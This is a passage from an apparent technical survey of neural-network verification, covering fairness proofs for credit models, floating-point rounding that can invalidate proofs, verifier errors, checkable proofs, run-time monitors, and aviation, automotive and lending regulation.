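| German Credit | 1,000 and 20 | 5 | 4 violated, 1 undecided | 5 | 33–99.8% | 0.3–32 seconds |
| Adult | 32,561 and 13 | 12 | 8 violated, 4 undecided | 12 | 19–91% | 1 second to 8 minutes |
| Bank Marketing | 45,000 and 16 | 8 | 7 violated, 1 undecided | 8 | 84–96% | 0.4–71 seconds |

The two studies used different protected attributes for German Credit and Adult, although Biswas and Rajan report that their verdicts hardly depended on the choice. Kim and colleagues also trained seven networks on the COMPAS reoffending data. Checking the largest, which had 10,000 hidden neurons, took only 101 seconds, probably because it had six inputs. Checking an Adult network with 200 neurons and 13 inputs took eight minutes.

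It is not surprising that all these networks failed. If the protected attribute has any influence on the score, it slightly shifts the boundary between approval and refusal, and the full input range will almost always contain some hypothetical applicant who falls between the boundary's two positions. Wurm says that trained networks typically fail a closely related property by a margin too small to matter.

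The certified share gives more detail, but it treats every combination of features as equally likely. The input range for German Credit contains over 435 trillion combinations, while the data describe only 1,000 people. One of Biswas and Rajan's published counterexamples involves two people aged 89 who work 59 hours a week.

A high certified share can also mean that the network hardly distinguishes between applicants. In German Credit, 700 of the 1,000 people count as good risks, so a network that approved everyone would be right about 70 per cent of the time. The two networks with certified shares above 99 per cent were 70.7 and 69.3 per cent accurate. The three more accurate networks had certified shares of 33 to 58 per cent.

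Newer tools have not made it routine to prove fairness over the whole input range. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, which searches for unfair pairs by following computation paths through two copies of the network. It can prove that no such pair exists only if it explores every path, and the number of paths grows too fast for larger networks. *NNV3* (2026) instead certifies fairness for one applicant at a time. For two Adult networks with 24 and 50 hidden neurons, its fairness tool certified 87 to 89 per cent of the applicants in under a second each when only the protected attribute could change. The share fell as the other features were allowed to vary more. If only an attribute with two values can change, a lender can check an applicant without a verifier by running the network twice. A verifier becomes useful when income or age may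 also vary over a continuous range.

### Training and repairing networks

In 2020, Ruoss and colleagues published LCIFR, a method for training models to be fair. One network re-encodes the applicants so that similar people end up close together. A classifier then undergoes certified training to give the same decision throughout each neighbourhood. The guarantee does not cover applicants far from the examples.

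In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) aim to guarantee fairness over the whole input range. They start with a network whose weights are close to zero, which Fairify can prove fair in 2 to 38 minutes, and train it with randomised values of the protected attribute. They state a theorem that each training step preserves fairness. They compare the method with ordinary training and LCIFR on networks with 124 hidden neurons, using applicants not used in training.

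| Data set and attribute | Same decision if the attribute changes: ordinary, LCIFR, Zhang and Sun | Accuracy: ordinary, LCIFR, Zhang and Sun |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | 88.5%, 100%, 100% | 75.5%, 74.5%, 75.5% |
| Adult, sex | 96.4%, 100%, 100% | 83.3%, 83.1%, 83.2% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 84.2%, 99.9%, 100% | 89.0%, 88.5%, 88.5% |

On Adult, the new method trained in 122 seconds and LCIFR in 497. The accuracy differences are too small to rank the two. The German Credit test set has only 200 people, so LCIFR's loss of one percentage point amounts to two people. LCIFR did much worse on data about law students, where changing the recorded sex left only 51 per cent of predictions the same.

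Zhang and Sun ran Fairify on the starting networks but only tested the finished ones, so the guarantee for the finished networks depends on the theorem. Running FairQuant on them would check that guarantee independently with little effort.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a program that repairs existing networks. ProF adjusts a network's weights until it can prove that each of 100 chosen people gets the same decision as all similar people. On networks from the Fairify and FairQuant studies, this took 18 seconds on average. Across the full data sets, the share of people whose decision depended on the protected attribute fell from 10.6 to 0.4 per cent, and accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points. The proof covers only the 100 people and those similar to them.

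A lender can ensure that the decision never depends on s by leaving s out of the inputs, or by giving the network the same value of s for everyone. The strict property then holds for all applicants, whatever the weights are, so a proof of it adds little. For the ordinary Adult network in the table, fixing the recorded sex would change at most 3.6 per cent of the test decisions. Verification is more useful for the looser form, or when the attribute has to stay in the model. Urban and colleagues give the example of a lender that may take age into account only above a certain threshold.

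### Stand-ins and group differences

Other inputs can still carry information about the attribute after it is left out. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan, and all earn $40,000. In group A, 80 live in the north of the city and 20 in the south, while in group B, 20 live in the north and 80 in the south. The network's score is the applicant's income in thousands of dollars, minus 20 for a southern postcode, and it approves scores of 30 or more.

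The network gives northerners a score of 40 and southerners a score of 20. Changing an applicant's group does not change the score, so a verifier would immediately prove the strict specification. Yet the network approves 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

The lender could add postcode to the protected attributes, as Urban and colleagues suggest. Any northerner and southerner who are otherwise identical then form a counterexample. But somebody has to list the stand-ins for group, and they can't be identified from the network's weights, because the link between postcode and group comes from where people live. Income is a harder case. If group B earns less on average, income also carries information about group, but a lender can't reasonably ignore it.

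Approval rates can differ between groups even without a stand-in for group membership such as postcode. Suppose the network approves everyone who earns at least $30,000, and 60 of the 100 applicants in group A but 40 of the 100 in group B earn that much. Approving 50 from each group would require a higher income threshold for group A, so some applicants with equal incomes would get different decisions, which violates individual fairness. Equal rates can also hide unfair treatment, for example if a model refuses women in one district and equally many men in another.

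Counterfactual fairness, in its original sense, is meant to account for stand-ins for the protected attribute, such as postcode. It requires that the decision would be the same if the applicant had belonged to the other group and everything that group membership influences, including postcode and income, had changed to match. Checking this requires a causal model of those influences, and *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) describes such models as difficult to build accurately. *NNV3* and Wurm use the same term for changing only the protected attribute, so a certificate of "counterfactual fairness" may not rule out discrimination through postcode.

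A proof about approval rates needs a model of who applies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes verifiers that draw samples from such a model and give guarantees that hold with high probability. A lender that knows which group each applicant belongs to can also count its approvals in each group.

### What public credit data can show

Of the three data sets in most of these studies, only German Credit (published in 1994) is about lending. Adult (1996) is about income, and Bank Marketing (2014) is about whether customers of a Portuguese bank will open a term deposit. German Credit covers only people who took out credit, so it doesn't show how refused applicants would have repaid.

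The data are still useful for comparing verifiers, since a lender's model may well have a similar number of inputs, but they are poor evidence of how fair lenders' models are. The ordinary German Credit network changed its decision for 23 of 200 people when their recorded age changed. A network trained on today's applicants with other features could do much better or worse.

None of these studies examined a model from a lender, and there seem to be no public figures on how many lenders use neural networks to approve loans. Tan's work on credit scoring suggests that most use scorecards and boosted trees. Anyone can check the strict property in a points-based scorecard by looking for points attached to the protected attribute. A boosted-tree model has the property if none of its trees uses that attribute. Neither check detects proxies, and a postcode can be a proxy for race in a scorecard as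 easily as in a network.

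## Does a proof about the network hold for the software and hardware that run it?

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the computers that run these networks store each number with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation. The program in an aircraft or a bank therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

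### How rounding can change a decision

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a network approves a loan if the sum 100 + 0.4 − 100 is more than 0.2. In exact arithmetic the sum is 0.4, so the network approves the loan. The computer, working from left to right, rounds 100.4 to 100, subtracts 100 and gets 0, so the network rejects the loan. If the computer calculates 100 − 100 + 0.4 instead, it gets 0.4 and the network approves the loan.

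Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem with larger numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The result is 0 in single precision, which uses 32 bits per number, and 1 in double precision, which uses 64. A neuron may add hundreds of products, and the order depends on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once. On parallel hardware, the order can even vary between runs.

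The resulting errors are usually tiny and matter only when two scores are almost equal. But a proof covers every allowed input, including those.

### Proofs that failed in practice

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such inputs systematically. From each of two standard data sets, they took 32 images whose labels the verifier MIPVerify had proved robust, and darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded. They then searched the permitted range around it for an image that the running network labelled differently. Across five implementations of the same network, they found a violation in 82 of 320 cases. A fast method of computing convolutions, which rounds less accurately than the others, accounted for 32 of these violations. The implementation with the fewest had 8.

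The images were chosen to be as close to the limit as possible, so the one-quarter figure does not estimate how often ordinary proofs fail. The looser bounds of CROWN, an incomplete verifier, gave some protection. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones, so it issued no false proofs for the darkened digits.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether loose bounds give enough protection, using a formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions. Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, but only for pixel changes with a total size of 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the usual limits for these networks, 0.14 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found no violations. When the same networks ran in half precision (16 bits per number),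 false certificates appeared at sizes thousands of times larger than in single precision.

Tampering with a network's weights can lead a certifier to issue false certificates. Murray altered the networks so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold while the function in exact arithmetic hardly changed. The altered digit classifier was still 98.3 per cent accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual limit, but 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 7.9 per cent of the certificates were false.

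Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden faults that appear only in certain computing environments. One network labelled 98.11 per cent of handwritten digits correctly in double precision but 0.11 per cent in single precision. Another scored 98.11 per cent when it processed images in batches of ten but 0.11 per cent when it processed them one at a time, on the same graphics processor with the same library. None of the eight verifiers they tested reliably detected the fault that depends on precision.

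For a developer who trains and verifies a network in-house, rounding therefore seems a minor risk at single precision, as long as the proof does not hold by only a tiny margin. The risk is greater for a buyer who accepts a supplier's network because a verifier approved it, since the supplier could have designed the network to pass without meeting the specification.

### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are large programs with ordinary bugs, and they also round their own calculations. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools. Agate had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and the winner, α,β-CROWN, one. The count combines false proofs with badly reported counterexamples, so it is a poor measure of how many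 proofs were wrong. SobolBox reports a specification as proved when its search of sample points finds no violation, and its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the supposed counterexample, but rounding makes this test ambiguous. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions within a small tolerance. This allowed inputs outside the specified range, and a specification that holds for all x from 0 to 1 may fail at x = 1.00001. Since 2026 the input must satisfy its condition exactly. A fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, then computes the output. If the output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample refutes any tool that reported a proof. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of violating the specification, the tool that reported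 it still gets full points, but the counterexample cannot refute another tool's proof.

The toy network from the beginning, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), never outputs more than 0.5, so the specification y ≤ 0.50005 is true. A tool that submits x = 0.5 as a counterexample still earns 10 points, because the output is only 0.00005 below the bound. A tool that proves the specification also earns 10 points, although the two answers contradict each other.

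This is a sensible compromise for a competition, since a tool is no longer penalized for a correct proof when another tool reports a counterexample that only almost violates the property. It does not settle which answer applies to a deployed network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime rounds, so a borderline counterexample may be valid there but not in exact arithmetic or on another machine.

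### Leaving room for rounding

A verifier can add the largest possible rounding error to its bounds. Murray's method does this for a simple kind of robustness check. Let m be the lead of the winning label's score over a rival's, and L a limit on how much this lead can change per unit of change in the input. In exact arithmetic, no change of size ε or less can alter the label if, for every rival,

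m > L·ε.

Murray requires instead that

m > L·ε + E,

where E limits the effect of rounding at the input and everywhere within ε of it. With m = 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the first condition holds because 2 > 1.5. The second holds if E is 0.1 but not if it is 0.6. Increasing L would not work as a substitute, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

The table gives the share of test inputs that the method certifies in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision before deployment to measure part of the error instead of assuming the worst case.

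| Task | Exact arithmetic | With rounding, worst case | With rounding, partly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| Particle-physics events | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its images contain more numbers and their overall magnitude is much larger relative to the changes being certified, so rounding uses up more of the lead. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the network for 62 characters has the same design and loses only 1.2 points. In double precision, allowing for rounding caused no loss on any task. In half precision, the method certified no inputs, so a developer who compresses a network to 16 bits would lose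 every certificate.

The method rejected all the false certificates Murray had found. It still assumes that each arithmetic operation is rounded separately in the standard way. In single precision, the software library TensorFlow breaks this assumption by replacing extremely small numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks with other code. Murray proved the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that applies it is unverified.

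An unknown order of additions is harder to allow for. Szász and colleagues show that ordinary bound propagation covers the deployed network's actual outputs if it uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as that network. If the order is unknown or varies, the bounds may miss some outputs, and adding the numbers in order of size does not always give the largest or smallest possible result. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point numbers only when it runs on a CPU. In the 2026 competition, it ran on a machine with a GPU.

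### Proofs that another program can check

If a verifier supplies enough detail for a simpler program to confirm its result, nobody has to trust the verifier itself. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added this ability to the verifier Marabou. Its proof is a tree that branches wherever the verifier split the problem into cases. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the network's equations into an obvious contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution.

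To argue by contradiction, we assume that y in the toy network is at least 0.6 for some x between 0 and 1. The network's equation is y − x + h = 0, where h is the second neuron's output.

- If the second neuron is inactive, then h = 0 and x ≤ 0.5. The equation becomes y − x = 0, but y − x is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.
- If it is active, then h − x + 0.5 = 0. Multiplying this equation by −1 and adding it to the first gives y − 0.5 = 0, but y − 0.5 is at least 0.1.

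A checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every possibility, do the multiplication and addition, and verify that the result is impossible. The check does not depend on how Marabou found the multipliers.

Isac and colleagues tested the recording and checking of Marabou's proofs on four properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou proved 113 of the 180 specifications, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million branch ends in total. The checker rejected the reasoning for 77 of the cases at these branch ends, spread over 16 proofs. The solver cvc5, which uses more reliable arithmetic, then showed that all 77 cases were impossible, so Marabou's conclusions were right despite errors in part of its reasoning. Recording the proofs added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking them took less time than finding them. However, the proofs did not cover Marabou's initial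 simplification of each problem, and the team had to turn off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds.

The result now depends on the checker being correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and also rounds its calculations. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement that uses exact arithmetic. It formally proves that the replacement's core applies Farkas' lemma correctly, but the whole checker has not yet been proved correct. Both checkers accepted all 90 proofs about a robot's navigation network, but the replacement took about 106 seconds per proof on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for the original.

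A proof can also be much longer than a counterexample, which is a single input. The size of a Marabou proof depends on the number of case splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*.

These proofs guard against bugs in the verifier but not against rounding in the deployed network. The checker confirms equations that describe the network in exact arithmetic, so even if the proof is correct, the property it proves can fail when the network runs on a real chip.

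### Networks and inputs with finitely many values

Developers can also change the network so that rounding errors don't affect its results. Quantisation restricts the network's numbers to multiples of a fixed step. If all the values passed between neurons are multiples of 0.25 and all the weights are multiples of 0.5, every correct sum of products is a multiple of 0.125. As long as a chip's total error is always below 0.0625, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple of 0.125 removes the error. Jia and Rinard suggest this as a way to make the verifier and the running network agree exactly, whatever the order of additions.

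The verifier has to analyse the quantised network, because a proof about the original does not carry over. The competition's three traffic-sign classifiers are an extreme example of quantisation, with binary weights. Only the network for 30 × 30 images has no ordinary real-valued parameters, and it is the least accurate of the three. Exact arithmetic makes a proof reliable, but a network that uses it can still violate its specification. In 2026 the tools refuted most of the classifiers' specifications and proved none.

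Rounding the inputs, as in the collision proof by Bak and Tran and the safety nets for lookup tables, leaves the numbers inside the network unchanged but allows only finitely many inputs, so a developer can run every case. If the developer runs the cases on the target chip with the final software, and that system always calculates in the same order, the check also covers all rounding errors. At 20 microseconds per query, running the 2.15 million grid points of HorizontalCAS would take about 43 seconds.

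The number of cases limits this method to networks with few inputs. Three pixels with 256 brightness levels each already allow 16.8 million combinations.

### Keeping the assumptions true in operation

A proof holds only for inputs within the range it covers. A run-time monitor can check each input against the certified limits before the network's output takes effect. With five inputs, this takes ten comparisons, one for each lower and upper limit. The monitor must also check the closed-loop assumptions. For example, a collision-avoidance proof that assumes the intruder flies straight no longer applies once the intruder turns.

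When the monitor finds a violation, a fallback controller takes over, such as a set of hand-written rules, a lookup table or a human operator. The monitor must switch early enough for the fallback to keep the system safe from the state in which it receives control. In the cooling example, the switch came 2.5 degrees below the limit. A fallback that starts when two aircraft are one second from colliding is useless, however good its rules are. The fallback and the switch therefore need their own safety argument.

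Range checks are of little use for camera images, since almost any image has pixel values within the permitted range. Murray's certifier could serve as the monitor instead, because it needs only 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop. The system would use the network's label if the certifier approved the input, and the fallback otherwise. On the test data in the table, the fallback would handle 4.5 per cent of handwritten digits, which may be tolerable, but 81 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs, which is too many for the network to be of much use.

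Such a monitor detects when an answer is unstable, but not whether it is correct. In the particle-physics task, the network was wrong on about 23 per cent of the inputs that the method certified.

Monitors also cannot check whether a sensor reading is correct. If a faulty sensor reports a wrong but plausible distance, the input stays in the certified range and the proof applies to the reported distance instead of the actual one.

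Retraining changes the weights, so the old proof doesn't cover the new network. The developer needs a new proof before each release unless the design guarantees the property for all weights, as some monotone credit models do. How much this slows development depends on the method. Murray's certifier takes about 25 seconds for a new digit classifier and its 10,000 test images, and about 37 minutes for the largest physics network and its 500,000 test events. ACAS Xu properties that took Reluplex ten days now take minutes.

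A new chip, library version or batch size can change the order of additions, even if the network isn't retrained. A proof that allows for any order still holds after such a change, but it has to be repeated if it relied on a particular order or on running every case on a particular machine.

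## What do regulators require, and has a formal proof led to deployment?

A company that has proved a property of its neural network, even accounting for rounding errors, still needs approval from aviation regulators to install the network in an aircraft. Regulators require evidence about the whole product and its development. They wrote their rules for hand-written software and are still adapting them to neural networks.

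### Why the rules for aircraft software do not fit

Developers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that US and European aviation authorities accept. They write down what the software must do, trace each piece of code to one of these requirements, and test the software against them. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, because code that no test has executed may do something the requirements don't call for. The demands rise with the harm a failure could cause, from level D for minor effects to level A for catastrophic ones.

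Neither check works for a trained network. In slides from Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) explains that no layer, weight or line of code represents a design choice that an engineer could trace to a requirement. Coverage fails because it is too easy to achieve. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100 per cent. For example, in the toy network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), one test at x = 0.7 runs the whole program and activates both neurons, but leaves the output at x = 0.4 untested.

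A formal proof could fill only part of this gap, because it applies only to specified behaviour, while coverage can reveal a function that nobody had thought about.

### What EASA proposes

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, wants developers to justify the learning process as well as its result. It calls this learning assurance. Developers must give adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning, and that the network also works on new inputs. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W:

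1. State what the network must do, and define its operational design domain.
2. Collect data that represent this domain, check their quality, and keep some for testing.
3. Train the network offline and verify it against its requirements, including its stability under small changes to the input.
4. Convert it into the program that will run on the aircraft, and show that the conversion has not made its behaviour worse.
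5. Verify this program on its hardware and as part of the larger system.

The last two steps address differences between the network analysed in a proof and the one used in operation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, an applicant who later changes the hardware or software platform must determine which checks to repeat.

A proof can serve as evidence when developers verify the network. In *IPC Project ForMuLA* (April 2023), EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings for ground maintenance. The report concludes that such methods can help show stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of EASA's objectives, but that the tools did not yet scale well enough. NASA (2024) also lists formal methods as possible evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them as one of several techniques still under exploration,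 alongside run-time monitors and automatic test generation. An applicant may therefore offer a proof but does not have to, and a proof would not cover most of EASA's W-shaped development process.

EASA's AI rules are not final. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and applies to systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

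In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which early applicants rely on for guidance, and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, which earlier issues largely left out, and advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) listed the evidence it expects, such as defined requirements, verification, robustness tests, control of data and versions, and monitoring in operation. The paper does not list formal proof separately, but it would presumably count as verification.

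EASA does not currently accept networks at levels A and B. The aircraft networks with the most thorough proofs would probably fall into one of these levels, because a wrong collision-avoidance advisory could be catastrophic.

### The US position and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works project by project. Applicants follow the existing rules where they apply, and settle anything new with the agency in an "issue paper" for the project. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA recommends starting with low-criticality functions and with networks that do not change after installation.

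In meetings with industry, the FAA has named six characteristics of a trained model for which applicants should set requirements and supply evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them as precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity and completeness of the data. A robustness proof gives direct evidence about sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input does. If-then specifications can cover part of the behaviour. A proof about the weights cannot establish expected error or level of confidence, which are statistical quantities, or completeness, which concerns the data.

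Two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard that both authorities could accept, as they already accept DO-178C. SAE calls it ARP6983 (AS6983 in some papers), and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It also follows a W-shaped process. The first edition was due in mid-2026, but Christensen and colleagues still called it forthcoming that August. It covers only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

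EASA worries that the standard will come too late for EASA's own rules, and the FAA objects that the draft stresses the development process over evaluation of the finished product. The FAA's objection should favour formal methods, because a proof is evidence about the finished network regardless of how it was developed.

### How the safety net fits the objectives

Christensen and colleagues' collision-avoidance design uses a store of correct answers to make up for the network's errors. They have matched the design to EASA's numbered objectives, three of which matter most.

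| Objective | What the applicant must provide | What the safety net offers |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | A numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs | No errors at any grid point, so nothing to estimate |
| LM-10 | Verification of the trained network against its requirements | A comparison with the table at every grid point |
| IMP-11 | The same verification for the program that will run in operation | The same comparison |

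They consider that the comparison also meets at least eight other objectives. Their argument is most convincing for LM-04, because EASA concedes in its guidance that the bounds from statistical learning theory are usually too loose for large networks, and checking every point in a finite grid makes them unnecessary.

The claim about IMP-11 needs more support because the objective concerns the program on the aircraft, and the published timings come from a desktop workstation. An applicant would have to repeat the comparison with the final software on approved avionics hardware, but this should be quick.

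EASA's draft third issue also splits LM-04 into two objectives, one for a limit derived in advance and one for a limit verified afterwards. Christensen and colleagues say the safety net satisfies the second objective. For the first, they acknowledge that the theoretical limits remain too loose for large networks. The mapping is their own assessment of two simplified systems, and no authority seems to have ruled on it.

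### What the rules for driving require

No standard or regulation for road vehicles seems to require a formal proof about a neural network. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. Developers must search for conditions that trigger such mistakes and show, through analysis, simulation and tests, that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, extends this to AI components. Developers set safety requirements for the component, manage its data, and argue from evidence that it meets the requirements.

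A safety argument for driving has to cover the conditions on the road. A proof that a network is robust to small changes in test photographs could be one small piece of evidence in that argument.

Regulators focus on the whole vehicle. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, an authority audits the manufacturer's safety documentation and has the car tested on tracks and roads. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, prepared for adoption in 2026, combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring after sale. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 uses a careful and competent human driver as its standard. In the United States, manufacturers declare that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and states such as California issue permits for driverless operation.

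This emphasis suits the technology, since requirements are easier to specify for a whole car than for its perception network. It also gives manufacturers little reason to pay for proofs about the network alone.

### What the rules for lending require

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, control the quality of data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to December 2027 at the latest.

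Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, criticize the Act for setting no acceptable failure rate and not specifying what form the evidence must take. A lender could therefore submit a proof of monotonicity or individual fairness as part of its documentation. But providers of credit-scoring systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so there is usually no outside authority that a proof could help persuade.

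US lenders do not need advance approval for a scoring model either. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and age, and the regulation that implements it requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. One of its provisions comes remarkably close to a formal specification. A scoring system may use age, but it must treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. If N is a risk score, a the applicant's age and x everything else, this becomes

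for all x, a and a′, if a ≥ 62 and a′ < 62, then N(x, a) ≤ N(x, a′).

A verifier could check this with two copies of the network, as it does for individual fairness. The regulation instead requires the system to be "demonstrably and statistically sound", which means that the lender must develop and validate it with accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically.

It is disputed whether the Act also covers practices that treat everyone alike but affect groups differently. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed rules under which it would not. A proof that the decision never depends on sex or race concerns only different treatment, so it would not help decide a case about unequal effects.

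The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set the pattern for banks' model-risk guidance in 2011. The guidance has three parts: a review of whether the model's design makes sense, continuing monitoring, and a comparison of predictions with outcomes. A monotonicity proof would help with the design review but could not replace the comparison with outcomes, because a monotone model can still be badly wrong about how many borrowers will default.

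### What approvals have rested on

A search of regulators' publications, trade reports and research papers up to early December 2026 found no approval that rests mainly on a formal proof about a network. The search was most thorough for aviation and much less thorough for driving and lending, where companies also keep most of their evidence private, so an unpublished case is possible.

The closest to a success in aviation is a Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces an algorithm that needs more computation, much as the ACAS Xu networks were meant to replace a large table. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying the function was not new and the aim was to test the path to approval. That process took more than a year of work with the FAA.

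Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results. They then agreed on a means of compliance, a method for showing that such a network meets the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no formal proof among this evidence. The network's limited role made agreement easier, since it performs a level D function and the pilot can ignore a poor suggestion. Agreeing on a method falls short of approving a product, and there is no report that the network has entered service.

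PilotEye, which uses a network to spot other aircraft in camera images, has a more important task. Future Transport-News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* gives its level as C and says that the manufacturer Avidyne applied for approval in December 2021, with the FAA in charge and EASA reviewing at the same time. Warwick, in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, reported that PilotEye's developer expected approval by early 2025. In October 2025, the pilots' association AOPA wrote that no safety-critical AI technology had yet been approved for civil aviation, and there seems to be no later announcement about PilotEye.

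Regulators have accepted ACAS X, but the version they accepted uses lookup tables. Katz and colleagues explain that a collision-avoidance system must pass tests over a wide range of scenarios before regulators accept it. During development, proofs by Jeannin and colleagues revealed unsafe advisories in a 2015 version of ACAS X, which the developers then began to correct. This may be the best example of a proof influencing an approved system, although the proofs concerned a lookup table and contributed by finding faults.

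Companies that plan to give networks larger roles in aircraft also rely on safeguards outside the networks. Joby Aviation, which helped develop the proofs about camera movement, uses machine learning in its autonomy system for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby told the panel that Evans describes that hardware and software around the network must detect a failure, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) also recommends run-time monitoring and a deterministic fallback.

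Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in December 2021 under UN Regulation No. 157. The approval was based on the audit and tests described above and on limits to the system's use. It drove only on suitable motorways, at first at up to 60 kilometres per hour, and a driver had to be ready to take over. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a driver in California under state permits, which are supported by road testing, simulation, the company's safety case and operating reports. Neither permission seems to depend on a formal proof about a perception network.

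Data centre operators usually don't need a regulator's permission to use a neural network. Google's cooling system relies on hard limits and a fallback rather than a formal proof.

### Bounding the failure rate instead

Levy and Perl propose to give up the demand for a proof and set a limit on the failure rate. In the first of two stages, an authority chooses an acceptable failure probability δ and a range of disturbances ε, such as a certain amount of glare or sensor noise. They compare this choice to a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in return for mobility. In the second stage, the developer estimates the failure rate with two existing methods, RoMA for single inputs and gRoMA for a whole category such as pedestrians:

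1. Draw a random sample of images from the category and keep those that the network labels correctly.
2. Create many random variations of each image within ε, run the network on them, and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Test whether these values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, rescale them with a standard transformation and test again.
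4. Calculate from the fitted curve how often the value would pass the threshold that counts as a failure.
5. Average the results over all images, and add a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality.

The system passes if the resulting upper limit is at most δ. Levy and Perl call this a certificate, but it is a statistical statement rather than a formal certification.

The method needs no access to the weights, so an authority or outside laboratory can test a network that its supplier keeps secret. It works for networks of any size. If the laboratory tests the final program on the final hardware, the results also reflect the effects of rounding errors. In an earlier comparison on ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of the exact failure rates and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours and timed out on slightly larger networks.

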